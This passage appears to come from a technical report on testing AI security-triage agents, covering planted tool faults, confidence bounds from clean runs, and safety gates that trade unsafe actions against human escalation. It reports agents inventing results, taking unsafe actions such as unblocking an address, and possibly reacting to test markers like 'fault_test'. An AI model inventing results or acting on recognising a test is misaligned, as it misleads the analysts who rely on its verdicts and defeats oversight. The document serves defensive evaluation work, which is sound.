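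A planted fault is informative only if the tester can tell what caused the wrong answer. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore plants faults only in tasks that the same agent has already solved without one. It also requires that evidence against the false value be available before the agent relies on it. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes one tool response, keeps the others the same, and compares the run with a clean one. After a developer makes a change, it repeats the same fault to see whether the change worked. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tests methods for diagnosing faults, removes every marker that would reveal the planted fault. The same precaution makes sense when testing an agent, which might otherwise react to a file name such as "fault_test".

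The tester wrote the log and so knows the right answer, which software can compare with the agent's verdict and the alert's final status. Gurram's tests showed that matching words in the agent's answer is not enough. Bilal and colleagues advise against using a language model as the only judge.

Testers should plant some faults that the agent cannot detect. If they delete the three logins from both the server and the SIEM, the agent will probably report that there were none, and it would be unfair to count that as a reasoning error. The test still shows whether the system's gate stops the agent from unblocking the address.

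### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose that an agent invents no result in 300 test runs. If its true rate of invention is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs would give a limit of nearly 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. One invention in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

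The calculation assumes independent runs, which is easy to get wrong. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent runs, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 300 runs are then worth about 107, and the limit rises to about 2.8%.

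Zheng and colleagues' strictest gate allowed no unsafe action in 216 trials. They report an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of unsafe actions, adjusted for similarity between trials. But 1.4% is also the limit for fully independent trials (3/216), and theirs used only 12 sets of business rules, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The 1% limit also applies only to the model, harness and kinds of task in the test. It covers only results the model invents, so the tester must separately count false results the model accepts. The limit doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts, because the tester measures an average over chosen cases and the attacker can look for a case that fails and keep using it.

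### Delay, staff time and lost automation

Stricter gates leave more work for people. Zheng and colleagues measured this on their simulated tasks:

| Gate | Unsafe actions | Handled safely without a person | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% |
| Two models, the agent's own source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% |
| One model, independent source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Checks chosen to suit each case | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |
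| Fixed rules, then an independent source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some gates also blocked safe actions. The safest gate in the table passed more than half of the decisions to a person. Zheng and colleagues assumed that people always decide safely, which is optimistic given how many analysts in Bono's trial accepted a false all-clear.

The automatic checks caused little delay. Fixed rules took milliseconds, and a check by two models took about six seconds on a laptop, more than half of it spent loading the models. Human approval takes much longer. That delay may be acceptable before removing a firewall block, but it is harmful before cutting off a computer that is spreading malware. An organisation might therefore let the agent isolate a machine at once but require approval to reconnect it.

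For alert triage, the extra staff time may be modest. AIDA escalated 18.4% of the alerts in its test, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the ordinary designs, but nearly all of the alerts it escalated were real attacks. The published rates imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would investigate about 120 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take 20 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours to investigate all 10,000.

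A real SOC might do worse, because three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in that test, and a more varied mix could contain many more doubtful cases. Requiring a second source would add more work whenever that source is missing or late. A SOC can limit this work by applying the requirement first to the few machines where a missed intruder would do the most harm, and counting how many alerts it leaves open before extending it to others.
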